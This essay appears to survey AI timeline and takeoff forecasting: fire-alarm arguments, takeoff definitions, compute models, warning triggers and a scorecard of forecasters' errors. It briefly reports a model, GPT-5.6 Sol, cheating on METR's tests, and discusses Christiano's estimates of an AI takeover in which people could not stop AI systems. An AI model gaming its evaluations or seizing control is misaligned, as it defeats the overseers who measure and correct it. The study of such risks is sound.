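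Yudkowsky concludes from this that every sign of AGI will be open to dispute, and that people waiting for a clear one will keep waiting. A society that ignores thirty years' warning probably won't respond sensibly to five years' warning either.

### Do fires have fire alarms?

Grace (2021) replied that even fires don't have an alarm of this kind. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a fire alarm was ringing too, and the people surrounded by actors still stayed in their seats. Grace thinks that when alarms do work, they work mostly by waking people up, or because somebody in authority will be annoyed with anyone who stays. They also give nervous people a reason to leave that they can cite instead of their own fear. Evidence about AI can give people a similar reason to act without any single dramatic event.

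In the reply, *Beyond fire alarms*, Grace expects concern to build in small steps. When there might be a fire, for example, one person asks whether the others can smell something, another sniffs, and a third gets up to look. Worry about the ozone layer spread roughly this way, from a few scientists to a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences and then to national bans on the chemicals responsible. A commenter on the reply gave COVID-19, Chernobyl and the Challenger disaster as counterexamples, because people did not act in time.

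These cases may be compatible, because each round of sniffing and discussing takes about the same time whether the hazard grows slowly or quickly. The ozone layer thinned over decades, which left time for many rounds, while COVID-19 cases were doubling every few days. Fission is a mixed case. The physicist Leo Szilard took Fermi's remaining 10% seriously and, though no alarm had gone off, got Albert Einstein to sign a warning to President Roosevelt in August 1939. But the full American bomb programme did not start until more than two years later.

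Yudkowsky's claim that no sign would win general agreement has held up. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* suggests that a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad could serve as an alarm if people agreed beforehand that human-level reasoning would soon follow. AI systems reached that standard in 2025, and people went on arguing. Yudkowsky's historical premise, that breakthroughs often seem decades away shortly before they happen, has held up too. Not long before an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, Terence Tao guessed that one would come in 2050, which is uncomfortably similar to Wright's guess that flight was fifty years away.

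The prediction that people would remain in the same state of uncertainty has done worse. The average forecast for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus fell from about 50 years away to about 5 within five years, according to Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord. By 2026, several leading AI companies were publicly backing a slowdown. That looks more like the gradual escalation Grace described than like a group of people pretending not to notice a danger.

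The case for acting early has to rest on how likely the danger is and whether anything useful can be done about it. The lack of an alarm is not enough by itself, because dangers that never materialise don't have agreed warning signs either.

### Four years before one

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by 19% a year, about six times the usual rate, so everyone would notice. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because he thought companies would put weaker AI to profitable use well before anyone built the strongest kind.

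History mostly fits this pattern. For AI Impacts, Kokotajlo looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without having already doubled within four times as many. He found two apparent exceptions, both before 3000 BC. One seems to coincide with the start of farming, which is not very reassuring, because farming is one of the few past changes people would compare with AI. The estimates for that period are also very rough.

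A takeoff can be slow by Christiano's definition and still feel abrupt. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a hypothetical AI that substitutes perfectly for human workers and triples its output every year. In the table, human output stays at 100.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 101 | |
| 2 | 3.7 | 104 | 2% |
| 3 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
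| 4 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 5 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 6 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles between years 1 and 5, and ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling, so this takeoff barely counts as slow. Yet year 3 looks like an unusually good year for the economy, and by year 6 output is doubling annually. If AI output quadrupled each year instead, there would still be no sudden jump, but the first one-year doubling would begin when total output was only 150, and the takeoff would count as fast.

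Yudkowsky objects that smooth progress in a technology can have abrupt effects. In a written debate with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he pointed out that an hour before the first nuclear pile went critical, it was almost critical but useless as a power source. He made the same point about chimpanzees, which share most of the human brain's design but have not got a tenth of the way to the Moon. His main expectation was that the economy would grow at about 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone.

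Christiano responds to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas companies try hard to make each generation of AI useful. That is a good reason to expect some early economic effects, though not necessarily large ones. Yudkowsky's examples show that a small technical step can have a huge effect, but he picked them for that purpose, so we can't use them to estimate how often this happens.

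### Why output may be the wrong thing to watch

Despite the historical check, Kokotajlo thinks economic growth is a poor guide to both timelines and takeoff. AI affects output only after companies have built products around it, customers have adopted them and regulators have approved them. He cares more about the point of no return, after which people can no longer do much about the outcome, and which could come before growth speeds up. For example, Europeans ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans by 1700, but world output did not start growing quickly until around 1850. An AI that cost a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive to replace many workers but might still be very good at politics.

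He allows that the order could also be the other way round. His claim is only that the two dates needn't be close.

So far, late 2026 fits Kokotajlo's picture. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, by the government's revised estimate, partly because companies spent money on AI. At that rate, output doubles in about 16 years. That autumn, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, and METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. Someone who followed only the growth figures would have missed both. This doesn't refute Christiano's 2018 forecast, since a four-year doubling of output could still come first, but economic growth has given little warning so far.

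The public also learns of advances in AI late. METR's estimate, for example, relied heavily on models that Anthropic had not released. If a company releases its models three months after it starts using them, and time horizons double every 3.6 months, the best model the public can see has little more than half the time horizon of the company's best model. The public then gets three months less warning. The delay would grow if companies kept their strongest models for their own research.

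### From a fifth of the work to all of it

In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson measured takeoff by what AI could do, whether or not anyone was using it. He defined takeoff as beginning when AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2022, and ending when it could do all of them. Davidson admits that 20% is fairly arbitrary, but a single success such as driving might account for 5%, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the world.

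The length of the takeoff is then roughly distance divided by speed. Davidson measures distance in effective compute, or computing power adjusted for better algorithms. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* gives his best guess that doing all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as doing 20% of them. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, that would take four years. But AI that can do 20% of these tasks can help with AI research. Suppose the pace doubles halfway, after the first hundredfold increase. The second hundredfold increase then takes one year instead of two, for a total of three years.

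Davidson's median estimate for the length of a takeoff was also about three years, with roughly a one-in-four chance of less than a year. Compute is a continuous input throughout his model, so a takeoff of under a year doesn't require a sudden leap.

The drawback is that nobody can tell when the three years begin. In the third quarter of 2025, AI succeeded at more than 70% of the text tasks that Mertens and colleagues tested, so it may have reached Davidson's 20% by then. But it may still have been well short, because a system that fails at nearly three tasks in ten is not ready to take over a job. If the three years did start in 2025, they end in 2028.

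A later milestone would be easier to recognise but leave less time. Ryan Greenblatt told Patel that AI would probably take over all AI research and development around 2030 or 2031, and put AI that beats every human at any job around 2033. Yet if he saw the first happen, he would expect the second within about a year. (The medians are further apart than that partly because he can't rule out a much longer gap, which pushes the second one later.)

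### Christiano's warning

In November 2026, Christiano gave three public lectures in Toronto. He had just spent two years as head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, and he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he was speaking for himself. In the version he and Wiblin published, he opens by saying there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By takeover he meant that AI systems would run things on Earth as people do now, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as one person fighting the US military. He saw meaningful risk even in the next six to twelve months.

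Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He also said that no model or set of comparable past events could produce such a number, so any estimate is a subjective opinion.

Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Christiano, in an interview with Patel that month, put "maybe a 1/3 chance" on superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed development down. Patel summarized this as an AI that could overthrow the government. Christiano did not himself give the one-third estimate for an AI described that way, but he said it was urgent to find out whether AI with that power was three, six or twelve months away. He put the risk of losing control within a year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down.

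The recent developments that had most moved one OpenAI Foundation board member were AI's results in mathematics and computer science and METR's findings at Anthropic. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he told the audience October's advances in mathematics had surpassed those of the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He granted that machine learning is messier and needs more computing power, but it also attracts far more money.

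If the one-third scenario happens, the takeoff will probably be fast by Christiano's 2018 definition, because world output growing at ordinary rates in 2026 can't complete a four-year doubling by the end of 2027. He already gave fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance in the 2021 debate, which Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarised the following year, so his view has changed less than it seems. But he told Patel that his most obvious mistake over the years was expecting slower progress.

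One researcher's estimate is weak evidence about a date, even when the researcher is well informed. Christiano's estimate also leaves a two-thirds chance of no superintelligence within the year, even at full speed. But he made the best-known case that people would see a takeoff coming, and he now doubts that the institutions meant to notice it would do so in time.

### Too early or too late

People who worry about AI often say that you can react to an exponential only too early or too late. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, helped popularise the line, but its origin is unclear. Epidemic planners had a similar saying. Michael Leavitt, US health secretary from 2005 to 2009, warned that anything officials say before a pandemic sounds alarmist, but anything they have done looks inadequate once it starts.

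We can test the saying on the lily. Suppose a crew charges $1,000 to come out, plus a fee for the area it clears. That fee is $100 today and doubles every day. The owner thinks that each day the lily has an 80% chance of continuing to grow and a 20% chance of dying by itself, in which case the owner pays nothing.

| Days the owner waits | Chance the crew is still needed | Bill if it is | Expected cost |
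|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $1,100 | $1,100 |
| 1 | 80% | $1,200 | $960 |
| 2 | 64% | $1,400 | $896 |
| 3 | 51% | $1,800 | $922 |
| 5 | 33% | $4,200 | $1,376 |
| 10 | 11% | $103,400 | $11,102 |

So there is a right time to act, after two days, and missing it by one doubling time in either direction costs at most $64. The saying is wrong about that, but it reflects a real difference between the two mistakes. Calling too early can never cost the owner more than $1,100, while the expected cost of calling too late keeps growing. Without the call-out charge, waiting another day would make sense only if the lily had a more than 50% chance of dying that day.

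Acting at the right time can also look like a mistake afterwards. If the crew clears a tiny patch of lily on day 2, the pond never fills, and the work can seem unnecessary.

In a May 2020 preprint, Sen Pei, Sasikiran Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman of Columbia University estimated the harm done by delaying control measures in the first wave of COVID-19. They fitted a model to infections and deaths in American counties, then reran it with the same measures starting earlier.

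| Start of measures | US deaths by 3 May 2020 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| As it happened | about 65,000 | |
| One week earlier | about 29,000 | 55% |
| Two weeks earlier | about 11,000 | 83% |

Each week of delay more than doubled the deaths. In a similar study of England, Knock and colleagues (2021) estimated that locking down a week earlier would have reduced first-wave deaths from 48,600 to 25,600 (range 15,900 to 38,400).

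These figures assume that people would have complied just as well a week earlier, when fewer of them knew anyone who was ill. The American study also stops counting on 3 May, so some of the people it counts as saved could have died later.

For AI, it's much less clear that the burden of responding doubles along with its abilities. Some responses may stop being available. Christiano gives the example of a company that pauses because its model is dangerous. If a rival government then steals the model, the company is in a close race with someone less careful. The company therefore needs good security before it pauses. This is part of why Christiano wants to slow down now, while companies and governments build the security and oversight they would need to stop later.

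### Planning for one date or for many

The simplest plan picks a date and works backwards. It is easy to explain, and it gives everybody the same deadline. But the most likely date, or the median, is usually the wrong one to pick. If x is the cost of being ready a month too early and y the cost of being a month late, the best deadline is the date by which the forecast gives the event a chance of

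x ÷ (x + y)

If being ready a month late is nine times as bad as being ready a month early, the best deadline is the date by which the forecast gives a 10% chance of arrival. In Eli Lifland's August 2026 forecast for the Automated Coder, that date came about two and a half years before the median. Two people who fully accept his forecast could sensibly choose deadlines that far apart because they disagree about how bad it is to be late.

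Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* for planning for the whole range of plausible dates. His own median for transformative AI (roughly, AI capable of taking over the world) is 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away. Even Kokotajlo, known for short timelines, had a wide range when Ord was writing. For AI as good as top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, his most likely year was 2028 and his median 2030, but his 80% range ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. That gave a 28% chance of such AI arriving during the current American presidential term, 35% during the next and 37% later, so a government that planned only for the next term, the most likely one, would be wrong about two times in three.

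Ord warns officials not to pick whichever date suits them just because experts consider it possible, and not to wait for the uncertainty to clear up, which probably won't happen until very late. He recommends that governments hedge against early arrival. He gives nearly the opposite advice to people who already work on AI safety, because he thinks they may be neglecting projects that take years to produce results. A book, for example, needs about five years to have an effect. Ord sees a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives within that time, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value.

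That calculation depends heavily on the one-in-five estimate. Somebody who puts the chance at 60% should count only 40% of the book's value. If the book would do three times as much good as the best quick project, it is still worth slightly more, at 1.2 to 1, but at 70% it is worth less.

A broad forecast also needs updating as new evidence arrives. Ord published his essay in 2026, before the autumn's results in mathematics and METR's report from Anthropic. A mix of projects that looked sensible then might need a different balance by December. A broad range doesn't indicate when to change plans, and a busy minister could easily take "some time between 3 and 100 years" as permission to do nothing this year.

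### Building the alarm in advance

Grace pointed out that fire alarms are things people build. People decide in advance how much smoke should set one off and what everyone should do when it rings, at a time when being cautious doesn't make anybody look frightened. An AI company or government can do the same by committing to a specific action once a measurement passes a specific level. Nobody has to guess the date, because if progress is slow, the measurement will just reach that level later.

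The trigger has to sit far enough below the dangerous level to leave time for the response:

trigger level = dangerous level ÷ 2^(time needed ÷ doubling time)

Suppose that AI becomes dangerous at a time horizon of one work-year (2,000 hours), that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and that the response takes a year to prepare.

| What the trigger allows for | Doublings below the dangerous level | Trigger level |
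|---|---|---|
| A year to prepare | 3.3 | 198 hours |
| The same, plus a three-month delay before outsiders can test the model | 4.2 | 111 hours |
| The same, plus measured horizons that are three times too low | 5.8 | 37 hours |

METR's estimate in November 2026 was about 40 hours, so the most cautious of these alarms would already have gone off. The least cautious would go off in about eight months. A threefold error is plausible, since the top of METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 was more than five times its central estimate. If the doubling time halved after the alarm went off, the year of preparation would shrink to six months.

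Choosing the dangerous level is as hard for a trigger as it is for a forecast. Measurements can also fail just when people need them, as METR's did when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its tests. A trigger based on economic growth would be harder to dispute but would probably go off too late. Using several different triggers would be safer than relying on one, but each extra trigger adds false alarms, and people respond more slowly after a few of those.

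A company that controls its own warning threshold can also disregard it. If the company is behind its rivals, it has a strong incentive to decide that the threshold was badly worded or that a particular test doesn't count. Even when the threshold is written down and the company is fairly cooperative, it can be unclear whether the threshold has been crossed, as METR's review of Anthropic's risk report showed.

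In 2017, Yudkowsky suggested that people who intend to start later spend a couple of hours every six months making the best plan they can for AI built with roughly current methods. They should publish the plan even if it isn't good enough. This schedule doesn't depend on an alarm, but with a doubling time of 3.6 months, AI's time horizon more than triples between plans, so twice a year may no longer be often enough.

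## How AI forecasters have done

Early forecasters of human-level AI mostly named dates that were too soon. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the champion in a match in 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

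In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to 1950. More than a third of the forecasters expected it 15 to 25 years after they made their predictions. Experts and non-experts gave similar ranges of dates, and predictions that had already failed looked much like those that were still open. Many of the predictions weren't based on a measured trend, so they are poor evidence of how well people extrapolate trends. Recent forecasters have had measured trends to work with, and some have given numbers and deadlines that others can check.

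### A tournament and a survey

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 experts and superforecasters answer 172 questions about threats to humanity and the technologies behind them. By 2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to the AI results that followed.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
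|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four mistakes are not independent, because anyone who underestimated language models in general would have made all of them. But the same people overestimated green technology, so they did not underestimate growth everywhere. They expected machines to remove between 0.3 and 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50.

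Over all 38 questions, the typical participant was no more accurate than a rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. Many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which favors both rules. Accuracy also had no clear relation to how much long-term danger a person expected, so we can't use the scores to decide whether to trust the optimists or the pessimists.

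A different group did much better. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest collected forecasts for the end of that year from 421 people, mostly its own readers. Half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. The table uses figures from Epoch AI's analysis. It shows two starting scores in some places because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open.

| Measure | When asked | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
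|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 41% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 81% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
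| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were close, with errors in both directions. Some people guessed too low on Cybench because they thought companies would not want to publish high hacking scores, a mistake unrelated to growth.

Revenue is the clearest case of people underestimating an exponential. The starting figure was out of date, and the companies were earning at a rate of about $6.4 billion a year at the end of 2024. Revenue then grew 4.8-fold in a year, while many forecasters had assumed it would double or triple. Their median forecast of about $16 billion was barely half the true figure. The error was smaller when measured in time, because at that growth rate revenue would have passed $16 billion about five months before the year ended.

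Forecasters with short timelines did no better than those with long ones. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the three project members who entered under their own names came 10th, 16th and 41st. Each did worst on a benchmark where progress was slower than he had expected.

### Cotra's forecasts of 2020 and 2026

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, has made two prominent forecasts that underestimated how fast AI would progress. In 2020 she estimated how much effective compute it would take to train an AI as capable as a person and how fast the supply was growing, which gave dates centred on the 2050s. Her estimate of the compute needed was an average of several guesses, such as the computing done by a human brain or by all of evolution, and critics focused on how strange some of these were.

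Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, drawing on a review by John Crox, traces most of the error in Cotra's forecast to the growth rate of effective compute. Her inputs put growth at 3.6-fold a year, but it was 10.7-fold. Crossing a trillionfold gap takes about 22 years at the first rate and 12 at the second. The compute thresholds mattered little, since a tenfold error in the threshold would have moved the date by less than two years at either rate.

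Most of the shortfall came from algorithms, which improved threefold a year, while Cotra had assumed 30%. Her main source, a study of image recognition, implied about 68% a year, but she lowered the figure because researchers might progress more slowly on a broad goal than on a narrow test they could optimise for directly. Her reasoning was sensible, but the adjustment made her estimate less accurate. She had also written that she spent less time on this input than on any other.

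In January 2026 Cotra forecast that the best AI would have a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th to 80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. She set her forecast slightly above the long-run trend in case the faster recent trend was real. Going from five hours in January to 24 by December means doubling about every five months.

Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she called this much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. She now guessed that the time horizon in December would be over 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it. She also doubted that such long horizons would mean much, because people split a year of software work into pieces of a few weeks, and teams of AI agents might do the same.

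By November METR's estimate was about 40 hours, the top of her original range. But reaching 100 hours by the end of December would take another 1.3 doublings in under two months, so the correction may prove too high. METR had changed its tasks by then, so the comparison is loose.

### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) described a takeoff in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within 2027. The team considered 2027 the most likely year, but their medians were later, and Kokotajlo's slipped from 2027 to 2028 during the writing. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested reading the scenario as faster than about 80% of the possibilities, and acknowledged that the team kept the year partly because changing it would be annoying.

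The dates then went out and came back. The milestones also changed, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| August 2025 | AGI | end of 2029 | |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
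| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The last row is a bigger change than it looks, because a superhuman AI researcher is harder to build than an Automated Coder.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, explained the shortening of that April. New models had stayed on the faster trend, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed him enough to lower his threshold for an Automated Coder, from a horizon of three work-years at 80% reliability to one. The best measured horizon at that reliability was then about an hour and a half, or 12 doublings short of the old threshold. If the growth were a plain exponential, the shorter doubling time would bring the date forward by 18 months and the lower threshold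 by another six. (The group's model lets growth speed up, so the total shift was smaller, at around a year and a half.)

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly above the prediction, and its valuation was well below it. By August, with more data, Lifland and colleagues put the overall pace at 70–90%. At a pace of 75%, the scenario was four months behind schedule sixteen months after publication, which was much better than most forecasts of the period.

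The non-technical predictions did worse. The scenario had China merging its AI companies' efforts by mid-2026, which did not happen, and the group considered its prediction about public attention to AI its largest error. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds the same pattern in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. Kokotajlo foresaw chatbots that reason in written notes and then become agents, but his predictions of a flood of AI propaganda and an internet split along ideological lines were less accurate. Forecasters could make technical predictions by extending a line on a logarithmic chart, but Nardo points out that no such line exists for how the US and China will deal with each other.

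### A result the model gave less than 4%

In November the group started with METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. They attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI and concluded that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues reported that this was five months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, with Kokotajlo's inputs, had put the chance of such a large acceleration by November at less than 4%.

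Seeing an outcome that had a 4% chance under the model should make anyone trust the model less, though such outcomes do happen. Suppose someone had been 90% confident that the model was roughly right, and thought such an acceleration had a 30% chance of happening if it was wrong. After seeing the acceleration, they should put the chance that the model is wrong at about 45%. Lifland and colleagues looked for the flaw in their inputs and their assumptions about automation but reached no firm conclusion.

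The measurement might also be at fault. At the low end of METR's range, an overall speed-up of 1.3, the same calculation would put AI's contribution at only about 1.2. AI's uplift to research also went from far behind the scenario to ahead of it within a year. In the February grading, it had been only 17% of what the scenario predicted, according to a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts. Some of that swing is probably real acceleration, and some may only reflect how poorly anyone can measure uplift.

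One of the group's new forecasts uses only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate. These futures were very unlikely under the model. The forecast's median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027, but it is later when the futures must also match a smaller acceleration in May 2026.

Simpler calculations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. One of them extends the recent rate of progress, with no further speed-up from automation, and still puts the milestone in 2027. Much of the November revision therefore depends on the recent rate continuing. That part would still hold if the model of feedback were wrong, but not if the recent rate were a temporary spurt.

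METR's staff had not expected so much acceleration either, and Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz was surprised that they hadn't expected it, because six weeks earlier Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times, and people at the AI companies had been saying similar things for months.

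The forecasters who moved their dates that month were not independent of one another. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes them as a small community reacting largely to a single, heavily redacted report. Even within that community, most people still thought the extreme risks were years rather than months away.

### Patel, Erdil and the feedback loop

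Dwarkesh Patel had long been known for doubting short timelines, and earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November (Patel, 2026), he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

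Patel changed his mind largely because of AI's results in mathematics, METR's report and the companies' own data. Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's research and development in February and 26% in August. Patel grants that AI has shown little sign of asking deep new questions in mathematics, but he thinks this matters less in AI research, where companies want methods that make models train more efficiently and don't need a theory of why they work. One weakness of the comparison is that a computer can check a proof with little computing power, while some ideas for training AI can be confirmed only in a large, expensive run.

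Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, brought him together with Kokotajlo, and they disagreed less about current AI than one might expect. Erdil thought that by the end of 2027 AI could beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

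Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about whether the growth rate will jump once AI does the research. Specifically, they differ over whether better AI, working with a fixed stock of chips and data, can improve itself fast enough to make something like ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that this produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%.

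The forecasts differ less in practice than the gap between 2027 and 2040 suggests. Anyone cautious enough to plan for the date by which there is a 10% chance of arrival would have a deadline before 2029 on Erdil's numbers too.

### A panel that says 2050

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of experts and superforecasters when artificial general intelligence would arrive. The median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). To count, an AI had to be on sale, beat a 90th-percentile professional at 90% or more of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as a person.

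These dates apply only if the milestone comes before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Allowing for the other 20% pushes the experts' overall median to around 2057.

The milestone is much broader than a superhuman AI researcher, which needs to master one job inside one company. But it's not obviously broader than the AI Futures Project's "top-expert-dominating AI", which would have to beat the best human experts at virtually every task. In November the project's members gave that a 35–65% chance before 2028. So the panel and the project are about two decades apart, even on similar milestones. The panel answered before the autumn's results, so the gap may have narrowed since.

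The panel's other answers suggest it expected slower growth. The best AI at the time had a time horizon of an hour and a half at 80% reliability. The median expert predicted that this would rise to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours by 2030. Before the survey closed, Claude Mythos Preview had already reached 3 hours 6 minutes.

| How the horizon grows after April 2026 | When it reaches eight hours |
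|---|---|
| Keeps doubling at the pace the experts predicted for 2026 | autumn 2027 |
| Adds the same number of hours each month as they predicted for 2026 | autumn 2028 |
| Experts' median answer | 2030 |
| Superforecasters' median answer | 2028 |

The superforecasters' date fits a straight line, but the experts' date is later than a straight line would give, so exponential growth bias can't explain the experts' date. The experts seem to have expected progress to slow down, although medians from two separate questions may not describe what any one person believed.

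Critics have also objected to the panel's methods. In an earlier question, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what share of the panel would eventually choose each description as the best fit. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, pointed out that even the slow scenario had AI doing half of all day-long freelance software jobs and robots loading dishwashers. Because there was no slower option, respondents might anchor on fast progress. Connacher Murphy, who worked on the report, replied that people who expected less progress could still choose the slow scenario as the best match, and that the question was not meant to cover the extremes.

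Bouchard's criticism of how the results were reported was better founded. Forecasters had predicted what share of the panel would choose the description of rapid progress, and the institute reported their average answer of 23% as a 23% chance of rapid progress. That is like treating a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote as a 55% chance of winning. A forecaster who was certain of the 23% share would give the same answer as one who was barely confident of it. The institute corrected the wording.

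The question about general intelligence avoided that error because it called for a probability. But it still depends on a future vote, so respondents had to guess both what AI would do and what the other panelists would accept. Small changes in wording can also shift forecasts substantially. In an AI Impacts survey that Bouchard mentions, asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" moved the median date by 69 years.

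In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues found that the economists they surveyed gave, on average, a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. Even if progress was rapid, these economists expected the American economy to grow only about 3.5% a year by 2050. Most of the disagreement within the groups surveyed was over the economic effects of very capable AI rather than how soon it would come.

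### The chance of a threefold acceleration

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot that separated ability from growth more carefully. Eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by as much as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

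Both groups then answered again, assuming that AI could outdo human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median barely moved, to 20.5%, but the superforecasters' rose to 18%. Much of their disagreement about growth was therefore about whether AI would reach that level. They remained far apart on what an acceleration would do to the world. Before making any assumptions, the experts gave a median probability of more than 18% to each of several extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, and the superforecasters gave less than 0.5%.

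With so few people, one or two different answers could shift a median a lot. The question also requires progress to average three times the old rate for two years, which is harder to meet than METR's finding at Anthropic might suggest. If progress runs at twice the old rate in the first year, it has to run at four times the old rate in the second. METR's finding covers one company and uses a different measure of progress, so the acceleration the pilot asked about has not happened yet.

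### What went wrong most often

Several of the late forecasts came from people who saw the right trend but gave it too little weight. Todd (2026) describes such a case in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In early 2025 nobody could be sure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. In August 2025 Todd predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most people on the institute's panel predicted. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. AI Digest's readers had correctly predicted the 2025 figure more than half a year before Todd's forecast, so a lack of data doesn't explain why Todd's forecast was too low.

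Cotra made the same compromise in January 2026. In 2020 she had lowered a measured rate because she doubted that it would carry over. The most common cause of these errors was doubt, reasonable each time, that the fast trend would continue or would apply to what mattered.

Misjudging compound growth played a smaller part in the errors. Todd admits to not fully appreciating that, on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%. The revenue forecasts may also contain some of this error. Cotra and the AI Futures Project worked with explicit growth rates, so their errors did not come from treating exponential growth as linear.

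Forecasters most clearly set the threshold too high in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a wide gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea.

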